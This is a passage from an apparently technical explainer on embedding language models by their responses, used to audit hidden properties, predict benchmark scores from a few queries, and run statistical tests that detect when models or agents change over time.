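| Who is the president? | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
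| In what year did the Titanic sink? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Titanic question is blind to this direction. A query is orthogonal if it is blind to every direction.

The DKPS averages squared distances over the queries, so a query set affects the map only through its average weight in each direction. Dropping the Titanic question would raise that average from 0.4 to 0.6, which would enlarge the map without changing its shape.

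A factorization always exists, because we can give every possible query its own direction. The factorization is informative only when *s* is much smaller than the number of possible queries.

### How many queries are enough

Let *ρ*_ℓ be the share of possible queries that are blind to direction ℓ. If we draw *m* queries at random, the probability that all of them miss this direction is *ρ*_ℓ to the power *m*. The probability that they miss at least one direction is at most the sum of these terms. If they miss none, any two models that the full set of queries could distinguish also have different positions on the map, and a classifier with enough labelled models can make use of that. This argument leads to the bound

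P(no classifier on the map beats guessing) ≤ Σ_ℓ *ρ*_ℓ^*m* + *γ*(*n*),

where *γ*(*n*) shrinks to zero as the number of labelled models grows. The theorem assumes two equally common classes and an embedding that preserves at least some of the difference between them.

To keep the probability of failure below *δ*, Helm and colleagues allow *δ*/2 for each of the two terms. If *ρ* is the largest blind share, it is enough to use

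*m* ≥ ln(*δ*/2*s*) / ln *ρ*

queries. For one direction, *ρ* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.05, this is ln(0.025)/ln(0.7) = 10.3, so 11 queries are enough. Other values give very different budgets:

| Directions *s* | Blind share *ρ* | Queries for *δ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 368 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 1,793 |

Going from one direction to ten adds only six queries, but the number of queries needed rises steeply as *ρ* approaches 1. If one query in a hundred is relevant to the hidden property, random sampling needs 368 queries, whereas an auditor who could pick out the signal queries would need very few. In the last row, each of 200 queries has its own direction, so the sample has to include all of them.

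Doing better than guessing is a low standard, since a classifier with 49% error meets it. The bound also treats a query with a weight of 0.001 the same as one with a weight of 1, although the first would be almost useless in practice. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that truly blind queries are an idealisation.

### Why more queries can't replace labelled models

The term *γ*(*n*) does not depend on *m*, so extra queries cannot reduce it. In the earlier simulation, a model's class depended on whether it had an even or odd number of ten traits. Even if the queries revealed every trait exactly, a new model would have only about a 9% chance of sharing its combination of traits with one of 100 labelled models, because there are 1,024 possible combinations. If it matches none of them, its nearest labelled neighbour may differ in a single trait, which would put that neighbour in the opposite class.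 More queries would not supply labels for the missing combinations.

Labelled models cannot replace queries either. In another simulation, Helm and colleagues held the blind share at 0.7 and added labelled models. The failure rate fell at first, then levelled off at a value that depended on *m*, because labels do not help with a direction that none of the queries touch.

The even-or-odd rule is deliberately difficult. When the class depends on one direction, a few dozen labelled models may be enough.

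### Estimating the weights from responses

The weights are unknown in practice, so Helm and colleagues estimate them from the reference models' responses:

1. Make a table with a row for each query and a column for each pair of models. Each entry is the squared distance between the two models on that query.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has one number per query, one number per pair of models, and a singular value that gives its strength.
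3. List the singular values in decreasing order and find the largest ratio between one and the next, called the spectral gap. The number of values before the gap is the estimate of *s*.
4. In each pattern before the gap, take the absolute value of a query's number as its estimated weight.
5. Fit the weights with either one bell curve or a mixture of two, whichever a standard statistical criterion prefers. If there are two, the queries in the curve nearer zero count as blind, and that curve's share of the mixture is the estimate of *ρ*.

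In the three-model example, every row is a multiple of the same pattern, so only one singular value is non-zero. The estimated weights of 0.89, 0.45 and 0 are correct apart from their scale.

The procedure doesn't use class labels, so a pair of models contributes to the table in the same way whether or not they share a class. The estimated signal queries are therefore the ones on which the models differ most, for whatever reason. If the models vary more in tone than in the hidden property, the first pattern may reflect tone.

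Random variation in responses can also make the procedure favor the wrong queries. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a study of how to identify the model behind a service, gives the example of "write a romantic poem", which may produce very different responses from the same model. Suppose two models have the same average response to such a query, each with a variance of 0.3. With one replicate per model, the expected squared distance between their responses is 0.6, even though the true distance is zero. A better query, with a true squared distance of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05 for each model, would give only 0.3 and rank lower. Helm and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all responses at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, the entries need at least two replicates and the bias correction.

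### Three audits

Helm and colleagues tested the method on the three collections already introduced: 100 adapters trained with or without political data, 100 system prompts with or without a preference for natural approaches, and 120 chatbots with or without access to restricted documents. For each collection, they wrote or selected 100 signal queries and 100 orthogonal queries so that they could compare this designed split with the estimated one.

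- **Training data.** Where the training data included political questions, their share ran from 10% to 100%. The signal queries were questions about politics and government, and the orthogonal ones were trivia questions of similar length.
- **System prompts.** Each prompt described an adviser in a field such as nutrition or personal finance. The prompts without the hidden preference told the model to judge each option on its merits. The signal queries asked for recommendations without using words such as "natural" or "organic". The orthogonal ones had factual answers, such as the square root of 144.
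- **Restricted documents.** Sixty chatbots had only the company's public documents, 20 also had finance files, 20 had personnel files, and 20 had both. The signal queries asked about internal finance and personnel matters, and the orthogonal ones about public information.

With designed signal queries, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

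| Audit | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 70% | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| System prompts | 61% | 67% | 75% | 96% |
| Restricted documents | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

The estimated split was also useful. In all three audits and for every number of queries, error was lowest with estimated signal queries, higher with queries sampled at random from all 200, and highest with estimated orthogonal queries. The difference was largest for restricted documents. With 80 labelled chatbots, ten estimated signal queries brought the error close to zero, while about 20 estimated orthogonal queries left it above 10%. The designed signal queries had even lower error, which favours designing queries when an auditor knows what to look for.

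The estimated splits of the queries matched the designed splits only weakly. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.17 for training data, 0.18 for system prompts and 0.15 for restricted documents. Shuffling the estimated labels almost never gave values this high, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. But with both sides weighted equally, the procedure put only about 70% of the queries on the designed side, compared with 50% for random guessing.

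Even this match may be partly unrelated to the hidden property. In the first two audits, many signal queries invited opinions or advice, while the orthogonal ones had short factual answers. Almost any two models give the same square root of 144 but different dinner recipes. Sorting queries by how open-ended they are would therefore recover some of the designed split. A stricter test would use orthogonal queries that are as open-ended as the signal queries.

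The estimate of *s* was 1 in all three audits, although the restricted documents covered two areas. Helm and colleagues suggest that finance and personnel were not fully independent, but the spectral gap could give the same result even if they were. If answers to finance questions depended only on finance access, and answers to personnel questions only on personnel access, the audit's mix of chatbots would still make the first singular value √3 (about 1.73) times the second, because a chatbot with both kinds of file differs from one with neither on all the signal queries. The procedure would find two directions only if the ratio of the second value to the third were larger than that. It recovered *s* reliably from about 20 queries in the simulations, but there the table had no noise and the remaining singular values were exactly zero.

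Accuracy on the system prompts rose from 61% to 96% with more queries, which also conflicts with a single direction. If there were exactly one direction, every signal query would give the same map apart from its scale, and one query would work as well as a hundred. The responses must also contain many differences specific to individual queries, which average out as *m* grows. Helm and colleagues found that failures declined at roughly the rate expected from the estimated *ρ*, but the theorem doesn't explain this averaging. They propose a future bound based on the total weight of the chosen queries instead of the number that are blind.

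**Other embeddings.** Helm and colleagues repeated the estimation with three other embedding functions. On the system prompts, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produced a split no better than chance (index 0.00), and text-embedding-3-small did barely better (0.02). Both embeddings worked on the other two audits. The system prompts were also the hardest to classify from one query, so the method is least reliable where an auditor would most want help choosing queries.

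All five distances tested gave splits better than chance, but the estimated blind share varied. For restricted documents it ranged from 0.37 to 0.69, so the budget for *δ* = 0.05 ranges from 4 queries to 10. The formula is therefore more useful for rough planning than as a guarantee.

### Choosing the set that best fits known scores

A different approach uses the labels directly and judges whole sets of queries instead of individual ones. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, wanted to predict a model's benchmark score from its responses to a few of the benchmark's questions. They noticed that with fewer than ten questions, the accuracy of the prediction depended heavily on which ones they happened to draw. Their remedy uses only stored responses:

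1. Draw many candidate sets of *m* questions at random.
2. For each set, build a map of the reference models and fit a linear regression from their positions to their known scores.
3. Compute *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the regression explains.
4. Keep the set with the highest *R*².

One demonstration used eight questions from the counting and probability part of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Sets with a higher *R*² on the reference models tended to give smaller errors on held-out models. The chosen set had a lower error than the average random set, both overall and for nearly every model. The advantage shrank with more questions, since large random sets are rarely bad. These results cover only one part of one benchmark.

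Judging whole sets helps when there are several directions. If the eight queries with the largest weights all concern finance, a map built from them can't show whether a model has access to personnel files. Step 4 would tend to reject such a set if the labels depended on both kinds of file. Helm and colleagues note in the classification paper that their method treats all signal queries as equally informative and does not check that a set covers every direction.

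The main risk of *R*² selection is overfitting. A regression on eight map dimensions and 20 reference models has an average *R*² of 8/19, or 0.42, even if the positions are pure noise, and the best of many candidate query sets will exceed that. With 95 reference models, the average for noise falls to 0.09. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard used in an earlier method, Metabench, which fits the regression on some models and chooses the query set that predicts best on others.

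Rubinstein and colleagues choose the questions on which known models disagree most. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the single question with the most disagreement is the most informative about a model's score. On MMLU, 100 such questions predicted accuracy with an average error of 1.07 percentage points, compared with 1.81 for 100 random questions with the same type of predictor. With one-hot vectors, this rule favours mostly the same questions as the discriminative factorization with one direction, because squared distance then depends only on whether answers differ.

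All these methods need reference models that have answered every candidate query. The training-data audit required 20,000 such responses. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* identifies the need for shared queries as a limitation of earlier methods that predict scores from a few queries, because stored results often cover different questions for different models.

### Writing better candidates

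Selection can only find signal queries that someone has already written. *AdaptPrint* instead uses a language model to write questions that lead to one stable line of reasoning but leave room for differences in wording and content, such as a product comparison with a fixed set of trade-offs. It recommends avoiding both requests for romantic poems and questions about trivial facts, such as who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, because most models answer the factual questions alike.

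*CAPTA* (2026) identifies the models behind AI agents using multiple-choice questions about preferences. A question about the colours of the rainbow is better than one about traffic lights, because it has seven reasonable answers instead of three. Neutral wording also helps, because all four models tested chose the lion when a question about animals included a word such as "best" or "most", but their choices varied more without such words.

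Both studies look for queries that distinguish models in general. These queries are good candidates for identifying a model but may not reveal a particular hidden property. For example, asking a model for its favourite animal would probably reveal little about whether its developer trained it on confidential documents.

### Whether chosen queries work on new models

A query set can overfit to the questions in the original pool or to the models that answered them. Overfitting to the questions seems to be a small problem. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) tested how well small selected sets of questions could predict which of two models would do better on a benchmark. The predictions were almost as accurate for fresh questions from the same benchmark as for the questions the sets were selected from, with a modest loss on MMLU-Pro.

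The evidence on new models is more mixed. Rubinstein and colleagues chose questions using models published before 13 January 2024 and tested them on later ones. The rank correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.987, compared with 0.986 when they split the models at random. But they cite an earlier study in which predictions became much worse when the new models outperformed all the reference models. They consider this situation an artificial stress test, but it is normal when evaluating a new frontier model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) similarly found that removing the strongest reference models harmed predictions much more than removing the weakest.

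A signal query can become orthogonal as models improve. For example, a question that distinguished the models of 2023 may get the same answer from every model of 2026.

For hidden properties, the three audits provide no evidence about models outside the collection, because a query's weight reflects only what varied among models with the same base and recipe. Before relying on a chosen set of queries, an auditor can partly check it by re-estimating the weights without the newest models or without one whole family. If different queries then get the highest weights, the original choice probably depended on the particular models in the collection.

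## Predicting benchmark scores from a few responses

Benchmark scores are among the easiest labels to collect for reference models, because public leaderboards often keep the responses of the models they have tested. Scoring a new model in full takes longer. In their 2026 study of cached responses, Helm and colleagues used a version of LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark, that takes 2,047 responses to score. They tried to predict a model's score from a small fraction of that number.

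### Position as a predictor

Suppose a benchmark has *M* queries, and we have the scores of *n* reference models and their responses to every query. We send *m* of the queries to the new model and build a DKPS of all *n* + 1 models from their responses to those *m* queries. As with other labels, we fit a regression to the reference models and use it to predict the new model's score from its position. The regression is linear, *ŷ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*ψ*₁ + … + *β*_d*ψ*_d, and we limit its predictions to between 0 and 1.

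The obvious alternative is the sample score, the new model's average score on the same *m* queries. It is right on average but noisy. If a model answers 60% of a benchmark correctly, its sample score on four questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 4), or 0.24. The map can reduce this noise by using information from models that respond similarly. It also doesn't require scoring the new model's responses, which helps when scoring means paying human graders or running code.

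### The nearest-neighbour proof

Helm and colleagues prove a result for a simpler rule, which copies the full score of the nearest reference model. They call one method query-efficient relative to another if, for every *m* below *M*, its expected error is no larger once there are enough reference models. Their proof that the nearest-neighbour rule is query-efficient relative to the sample score rests on two assumptions:

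- **Smooth scores.** The full scores of two models differ by at most *γ* times the distance between their true perspectives, for some constant *γ*.
- **A dense supply of reference models.** However small a neighbourhood we draw around the new model, a randomly chosen reference model has some chance of falling inside it.

Let *c* be the largest error in any estimated position, and let *δ* be the estimated distance from the new model to its nearest neighbour. The argument is then short:

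1. By the smoothness assumption, the prediction error is at most *γ* times the true distance between the two models.
2. Each of the two positions is off by at most *c*, so the true distance is at most *δ* + 2*c*.
3. With enough reference models, at least one is truly within a small distance *ε* of the new model. Its estimated distance is at most *ε* + 2*c*, so *δ* is no larger than that.
4. The prediction error is therefore at most *γ*(*ε* + 4*c*).

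Adding reference models reduces *ε*, and adding replicates reduces *c*. At temperature zero, *c* is 0 with one response per query. The error of the sample score doesn't depend on the number of reference models, so the nearest neighbour's prediction eventually becomes more accurate than the sample score.

The smoothness assumption is very strong when *m* is small. With a single multiple-choice question, all the models that choose option B share one position, so the assumption requires them to have the same score on the full benchmark. Helm and colleagues say that for *m* below *M* the assumption holds only in a probabilistic sense. Without it, the nearest-neighbour rule can stay worse than the sample score, because it copies one score at random from models whose scores may vary widely.

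Averaging over more neighbours as *n* grows would avoid this problem. The squared error would then approach the lowest that any rule based on position can achieve. If the position also determines which of the *m* responses are correct, the sample score is one such rule, so its error can't be lower in the limit.

The limited number of reference models is a practical obstacle. If models are spread evenly in eight dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many models. Helm and colleagues had at most 95 models and used linear regression in their main experiments because it was more accurate than copying or averaging neighbours' scores.

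### The test on HELM-Lite

HELM-Lite is a public suite of benchmarks, and HELM stands for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. The team used four of its tasks: LegalBench, MedQA's medical exam questions, WMT-14 translation into English, and MATH. They encoded multiple-choice answers as one-hot vectors and embedded free-text responses with Google's gemini-embedding-001. Every model had one response per query, and the maps had eight dimensions.

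To keep close relatives out of the reference set, they held out one family at a time, in practice all the models from one developer. This doesn't remove relatives from other developers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which made almost identical errors in the study by Kim and colleagues, were both in the collection and counted as different families. One such pair should have little effect on an average over 95 models.

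Besides the sample score, the comparison included the average score of the reference models, which ignores the new model's responses, and item response theory. As in the jailbreak test, the version was the Rasch model, which gives a model of ability *θ* the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

of correctly answering a question of difficulty *b*. Suppose a model gets two of four questions right, and all four have difficulty 1. Its most likely ability is 1, where the formula gives 50%. If the rest of the benchmark has difficulty 0, the model should get about 73% of it right, so the method corrects for an unlucky draw of hard questions. It works badly with a single question, because one right or wrong answer pushes the ability estimate to an extreme.

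The table gives the mean absolute error of each method, on a scale where a perfect score is 1:

| Task | Queries | Reference mean | Sample score | Item response theory | DKPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 4 | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.171 | 0.068 |
| LegalBench | 64 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| MedQA | 4 | 0.131 | 0.177 | 0.155 | 0.097 |
| MedQA | 64 | 0.131 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| WMT-14 | 4 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
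| WMT-14 | 64 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.128 | 0.016 |
| MATH | 4 | 0.234 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| MATH | 64 | 0.234 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.070 |

With four queries, the DKPS was the most accurate method on every task. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, *m*, so it would take about 32 LegalBench queries for the sample score to match the DKPS with four.

Some of this advantage comes from the reference models' scores alone, not from the map. With one LegalBench query, the DKPS had an error of 0.090, far below the sample score's 0.462, but the reference mean had an error of 0.093 with no queries. A fairer comparison would be with a weighted average of the reference mean and the sample score. If two estimates have independent errors of typical size *a* and *b*, the best weighted average has an error of about *ab*/√(*a*² + *b*²). For four queries, this gives 0.084 on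 LegalBench and 0.136 on MATH. The DKPS still had lower errors, 0.068 and 0.105, so similarity between models does provide useful information.

By 16 queries on MATH, the sample score had become more accurate than the DKPS. Between 16 and 64 queries, its error halved from 0.079 to 0.039, while the error of the DKPS fell only from 0.082 to 0.070, probably because text embeddings barely reflect whether a long solution ends in the right number, so extra queries add little information about correctness. Item response theory did poorly on WMT-14 because the Rasch model is designed for right-or-wrong scores, while translations receive partial credit.

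### Combining the estimates

Helm and colleagues also combined the two estimates into an ensemble,

*ŷ* = *α* × sample score + (1 − *α*) × DKPS prediction,

with *α* = *m*/*M*. The sample score gets little weight when *m* is small and all the weight when the model has responded to everything. The ensemble was about as accurate as the DKPS with few queries and slightly better with many.

The weight on the sample score, *α*, grows too slowly. At 64 of MATH's 437 queries, *α* was only 15%, and the ensemble's error was 0.061, compared with 0.039 for the sample score alone. If the errors of the two estimates were independent, the best weight would be about 76%. Helm and colleagues recommend using about 10% of the full set of queries to evaluate a new model. For MATH, that is 44 queries, and the sample score alone is already more accurate than their ensemble at that point.

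Adding the ability estimate from item response theory to the regression as a ninth coordinate helped more. With 64 queries, this ensemble had an error of 0.031 on LegalBench, 0.032 on MedQA and 0.042 on MATH. It was the best method or close to it in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and query budget.

The choice of embedding function matters most when there are few queries. Helm and colleagues compared six embedding functions on the counting and probability part of MATH. With one query, the best (gemini-embedding-001) had an error about 20% lower than the worst (all-MiniLM, a small model). By 30 queries, all six performed about equally well. Larger embedding models were not consistently better.

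The choice of reference models can matter even more than the choice of queries. With 20 randomly chosen reference models instead of the full set, the median error on MATH was 0.127, but a quarter of the errors were above 0.201 and the worst was 0.427. Choosing the queries by *R*², as described earlier, reduces the risk of using a poor set of queries.

### When models have answered different queries

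The DKPS needs responses from every model to the same queries, and stored results often don't include them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects scores on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. Every Eval Ever, a community archive of individual responses, covers 165 models, but 59% of the model pairs in it share no benchmark.

The product kernel perspective space (PKPS) from *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* removes this requirement by also comparing responses to similar queries, so it embeds the queries too. Let *u*ⱼ be the vector for query *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ the vector for model *i*'s response to it. The affinity of models *i* and *h* is

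*A*ᵢₕ = Σⱼ Σₗ *k*_Q(*u*ⱼ, *u*ₗ) *k*_R(*x*ᵢⱼ, *x*ₕₗ) / Σⱼ Σₗ *k*_Q(*u*ⱼ, *u*ₗ),

where *j* runs over the queries that model *i* answered and *l* over those that model *h* answered. The response kernel *k*_R measures how similar two responses are, and the query kernel *k*_Q determines how much each comparison counts. The squared distance between the models is *A*ᵢᵢ + *A*ₕₕ − 2*A*ᵢₕ, and classical scaling turns the distances into a map as before. Because each affinity has its own denominator, the distances may not fit any arrangement of points exactly, so the method replaces negative eigenvalues with zero.

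Suppose model A answers an algebra question with the vector (1, 0) and a contract law question with (0, 1). Model B answers a different algebra question and a different contract law question. Let *k*_R be the inner product, and let *k*_Q be 1 for identical questions, 0.8 for different questions on the same subject and 0.1 for questions on different subjects. If B's responses match A's on each subject, the affinity between them is (0.8 + 0.8)/1.8 = 0.89. Each model's affinity with itself is 2/2.2 = 0.91, so the distance is 0.20. If B swaps its two responses, their affinity drops to 0.2/1.8 = 0.11 and the distance rises to 1.26.

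Models that behave alike still have a distance of 0.20 because each model's affinity with itself includes comparing every response with itself, which always gives a perfect match. With *m* queries, these are only *m* of the *m*² comparisons, so their effect shrinks as the models answer more queries.

The query kernel in the experiments was exp(−‖*u* − *u*′‖²/(2*σ*²)), whose width *σ* sets how similar two queries must be for the pair to count. A very narrow kernel gives no weight to pairs of different queries, so the PKPS becomes the ordinary DKPS when all models have answered the same queries. If two models share no queries, both sums approach zero and the limiting distance is undefined. A very wide kernel gives every pair of queries the same weight, so the distance is measured between the models' average responses, regardless of which response belongs to which query. In the example, this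 distance is zero even when B swaps its responses.

### The price of unshared queries

The paper bounds the error in the estimated positions when every model has answered at least *m* queries. With probability at least 1 − *η*, after a suitable rotation or reflection, no position is off by more than

*C* *κ*⁻² *λ*_d^(−1/2) (1 + *β*) *n* √(log(4*n*²/*η*) / (2*m*)).

Here *λ*_d is the *d*-th largest eigenvalue of the true double-centred table, and *β* is large when *λ*_d is hard to distinguish from the next eigenvalue. When models don't share queries, the bound is multiplied by *κ*⁻², where *κ* is the smallest average query-kernel value between the queries of any two models. If *κ* is 0.5, the bound is 4 times as large as for *κ* = 1. Since the error falls with √*m*, offsetting this increase takes 16 times as many queries. For *κ* = 0.1, it takes 10,000 times as many.

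A wider kernel raises *κ* but blurs the differences between queries. Cross-validation selects the width, with exact matching among the options. Wide kernels worked best on both collections of real models. The bound is too loose to give a useful number because the constant *C* is at least 424 for responses of length 1.

A second theorem shows that, with enough reference models, the PKPS is very likely to be at least as accurate as the DKPS. The proof relies on a selection rule that abandons exact matching only if the improvement on held-out models exceeds the margin of error. If no two models share a query, the DKPS can do no better than predict the average score, and the PKPS improves on that whenever its positions carry some information about the scores.

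### Results on two collections

The researchers tested the PKPS on 93 models from HELM-Lite with 18 tasks and on 45 models from Every Eval Ever with 16 tasks. The second collection includes much newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model answered its own random selection of *m* queries per task, and the researchers again held out all models from one developer at a time. They predicted scores from the five nearest neighbours and chose the ensemble's weights by cross-validation.

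| Collection | Queries per task | Sample score | Item response theory | DKPS | PKPS | Ensemble of PKPS and sample score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 1 | 0.292 | 0.348 | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| HELM | 8 | 0.092 | 0.343 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.073 |
| Every Eval Ever | 1 | 0.224 | 0.157 | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| Every Eval Ever | 8 | 0.081 | 0.139 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.050 |

On HELM with eight queries per task, the plain sample score had a lower error than the PKPS (0.092 versus 0.109). With that many queries, the sample score's noise was smaller than the PKPS error that remains when a model's neighbours have somewhat different scores. The ensemble was the most accurate method in all four rows. Item response theory was at a disadvantage because the models shared few questions from which to estimate difficulties.

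One query per task requires 18 responses from each HELM model, and the PKPS uses all of them to predict every score. That suits someone who wants all 18 scores, but someone interested in one task would also need responses for the other 17. The comparison also omits the reference mean. The earlier HELM-Lite results suggest that the reference mean's error on these tasks would be about 0.14 or a little more, so the first query per task may have reduced the error only slightly.

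The PKPS was barely better than the DKPS on HELM at *m* = 8, probably because the query sets overlapped by chance. Some tasks have only 30 to 60 queries, and two random selections would share about 15 of their 144 queries on average. In a simulation with four queries per task, the DKPS did worse than the sample score when models shared no queries, but it matched the PKPS when they shared one query per task. Benchmark organisers who can ask every model a few common questions may therefore not need the more general PKPS.

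The PKPS can also predict a model's score on a task it hasn't answered any questions from, using its responses to other tasks. The usual approach, low-rank matrix completion, uses only the table of known scores and assumes that a few traits of each model and benchmark explain most of the scores. With half the scores missing and only ten models, the PKPS had an error of 0.120 on HELM, compared with 0.139 for matrix completion. With all 93 models, the difference almost disappeared (0.104 and 0.105). On Every Eval Ever, the PKPS still had a lower error with all 45 models (0.070, compared with 0.096).

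### Models stronger than every reference model

A nearest-neighbour prediction cannot exceed the highest score among the reference models. If the best of them scores 0.80 and a new model would score 0.95, the prediction is at least 0.15 too low, no matter how many queries the new model answers. Linear regression can predict a score above 0.80, but it assumes that the trend among weaker models continues. Helm and colleagues reply that most people evaluate models below the frontier, or check that a modification has not made a model worse.

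Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much this limit matters for other methods. They tested 11 ways of predicting a score from 50 questions on 19 benchmarks. In one test, they split the models at random. In the other, they used the weakest half of the models as references and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

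| Method | Random split | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Sample score | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Linear regression on the 50 results | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory, combined with representative questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression went from one of the best methods to one of the worst, and using more questions barely reduced its error. With 200 questions, its error on stronger models was still 11.1 points, while the sample score's error had fallen to 2.0.

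None of the 11 methods used the DKPS, but its linear version probably has the same weakness. For multiple-choice questions, its coordinates are principal components of the models' answers, so it is also a linear regression on the answers to a few questions.

AIPW held up because it corrects its own predictions. It learns to predict the new model's result on each question from the reference models' results on it. Suppose the new model gets 90% of 50 questions right, while the predictions average 70% on those questions and 68% on the other 950. The 50 questions were slightly easier than the rest, so AIPW lowers the sample score by 95% of the 2-point difference, to 88.1%. Only the difference between the two prediction averages enters the estimate, so it doesn't matter that the predictions are 20 points too low.

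Holding out model families does not test how well a method predicts the scores of models stronger than its references. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested both held-out families and stronger models, using 30 reference models and a tenth of each benchmark's questions. Their best method had an error of about 1.5 points whether or not the references included the new model's family. When the references came from the weaker half and the new models from the top 30%, the error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for a plain random sample. The good results of Helm and colleagues on held-out families are therefore little evidence about a model that outperforms every reference.

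*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested a related method that uses the text of responses instead of scores. It took questions that the three best reference models had all answered correctly, and tried to use newer models' correct solutions to predict those models' performance on harder questions. Predictions from text embeddings were not significantly better than a baseline that used the reference models' average ability. Predictions from a language model that compared pairs of solutions had about a fifth of the baseline's squared error. But in maths and science, this method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten half-year periods, and language-model judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

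Someone with a few dozen scored responses can check for this problem before trusting the map. If the new model outscores every reference model on those questions, its own sample score, perhaps with the AIPW correction, is the safer estimate.

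## Following models as they change

A map of models shows them as they were when they responded. A provider can later replace the weights behind the same name, edit the default instructions or move the model to different hardware. Some systems also keep learning from the documents and messages they receive. Repeating the same queries at intervals can reveal such changes, but only if the positions from different dates are in the same coordinate system.

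### Why two maps don't line up

Suppose models A, B and C lie on a line in January, with a distance of 1 between neighbours. By June, C has moved and is 4 away from B, while A and B are the same as before. Classical scaling puts the origin at the average of the models, so C's move shifts everyone's coordinates:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, separate map | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| June, separate map | −2 | −1 | 3 |
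| January, joint map | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| June, joint map | −1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

On the separate maps, all three models seem to have moved. The June map could also come out as its mirror image, with C at −3.

The joint map has six points, one for each model at each date, and only C moves. This works only if the embedding function is the same at both dates, so the text of the responses is worth storing along with the vectors.

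The alternative is to align the separate maps. Procrustes alignment on all three models doesn't help here, because both maps already have their average at zero. Aligning on A and B alone moves June's positions to −1, 0 and 4, which correctly shows that only C moved. This requires models known to be unchanged, such as open-weight models the investigator runs with fixed settings. A map with *d* dimensions needs at least *d* + 1 such models to fix its position and orientation.

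In continuous monitoring, adding each new date to the joint map would change the whole map, including past positions. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) suggest either placing new points on a map from a reference period with out-of-sample formulas, or recomputing the map over short windows and aligning each one with a fixed reference. The first option requires checking how far each new point lies from the plane of the map, as with any out-of-sample point.

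### Testing whether one model has moved

Even an unchanged model will appear to move because of sampling noise. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems*, by Bridgeford and Helm, gives a test for whether a movement is larger than this noise would produce. They call the joint map the temporal data kernel perspective space. They study agents, which here means models together with their tools, memory and documents.

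The test for one agent compares its positions at two dates:

1. Measure the distance between the two positions.
2. For each query, pool the replicates from both dates and divide them at random into two sets of the original size.
3. Average each set, place both on the original map without changing its axes, and measure the distance again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then compute the p-value from the share of shuffled distances at least as large as the actual one.

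Shuffling removes any systematic difference between the dates but keeps the variation among responses. The axes stay fixed because recomputing the map could rotate it, or the shuffled agent could change the positions of all the others.

Bridgeford and Helm tried the test on simulated agents, about half of which changed between two dates. When the change was small and the test used 10 queries and 25 replicates, its power rose from 55% with two agents to 90% with 100. More agents help because they make the axes more stable.

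The test gave false alarms for 5 to 10% of unchanged agents when the intended rate was 5%. The cause is that the same replicates determine both the axes and the distance being tested. A second version avoids this by using half the replicates for the axes and the other half for the test. With 25 agents, 10 queries and a larger change, the two versions compared as follows:

| Replicates | False alarms, standard | False alarms, split | Power, standard | Power, split |
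|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2% | 3.9% | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| 20 | 7.3% | 4.7% | 90.5% | 78.0% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

A change that affects few queries is easy to miss. In simulations with 20 queries, the split test had 79% power when the change affected all of them, 39% when it affected half, and 6% when it affected one, which is barely more than the false-alarm rate. Power returned to 80% when the change on that one query was about 4.5 times as large, which made the total squared change the same as when all 20 queries changed. Monitoring with general questions may therefore miss a moderate change on a single topic.

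### Testing a group

The group test computes an energy distance between the agents' positions at the two dates. To estimate how large this distance could be by chance, it repeatedly swaps each agent's two dates with probability ½ and recomputes the distance. It reuses the existing positions, so it takes far less computation than testing every agent separately.

In simulations of a small change, with 25 queries and 10 replicates, the test's power rose from about 50% with 10 agents to over 95% with 80, and its false alarm rate stayed near 5%. But the test can miss changes that cancel out. If half the group moves from left to right and the other half from right to left, the group as a whole looks the same at both dates.

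### Ninety-nine digital politicians

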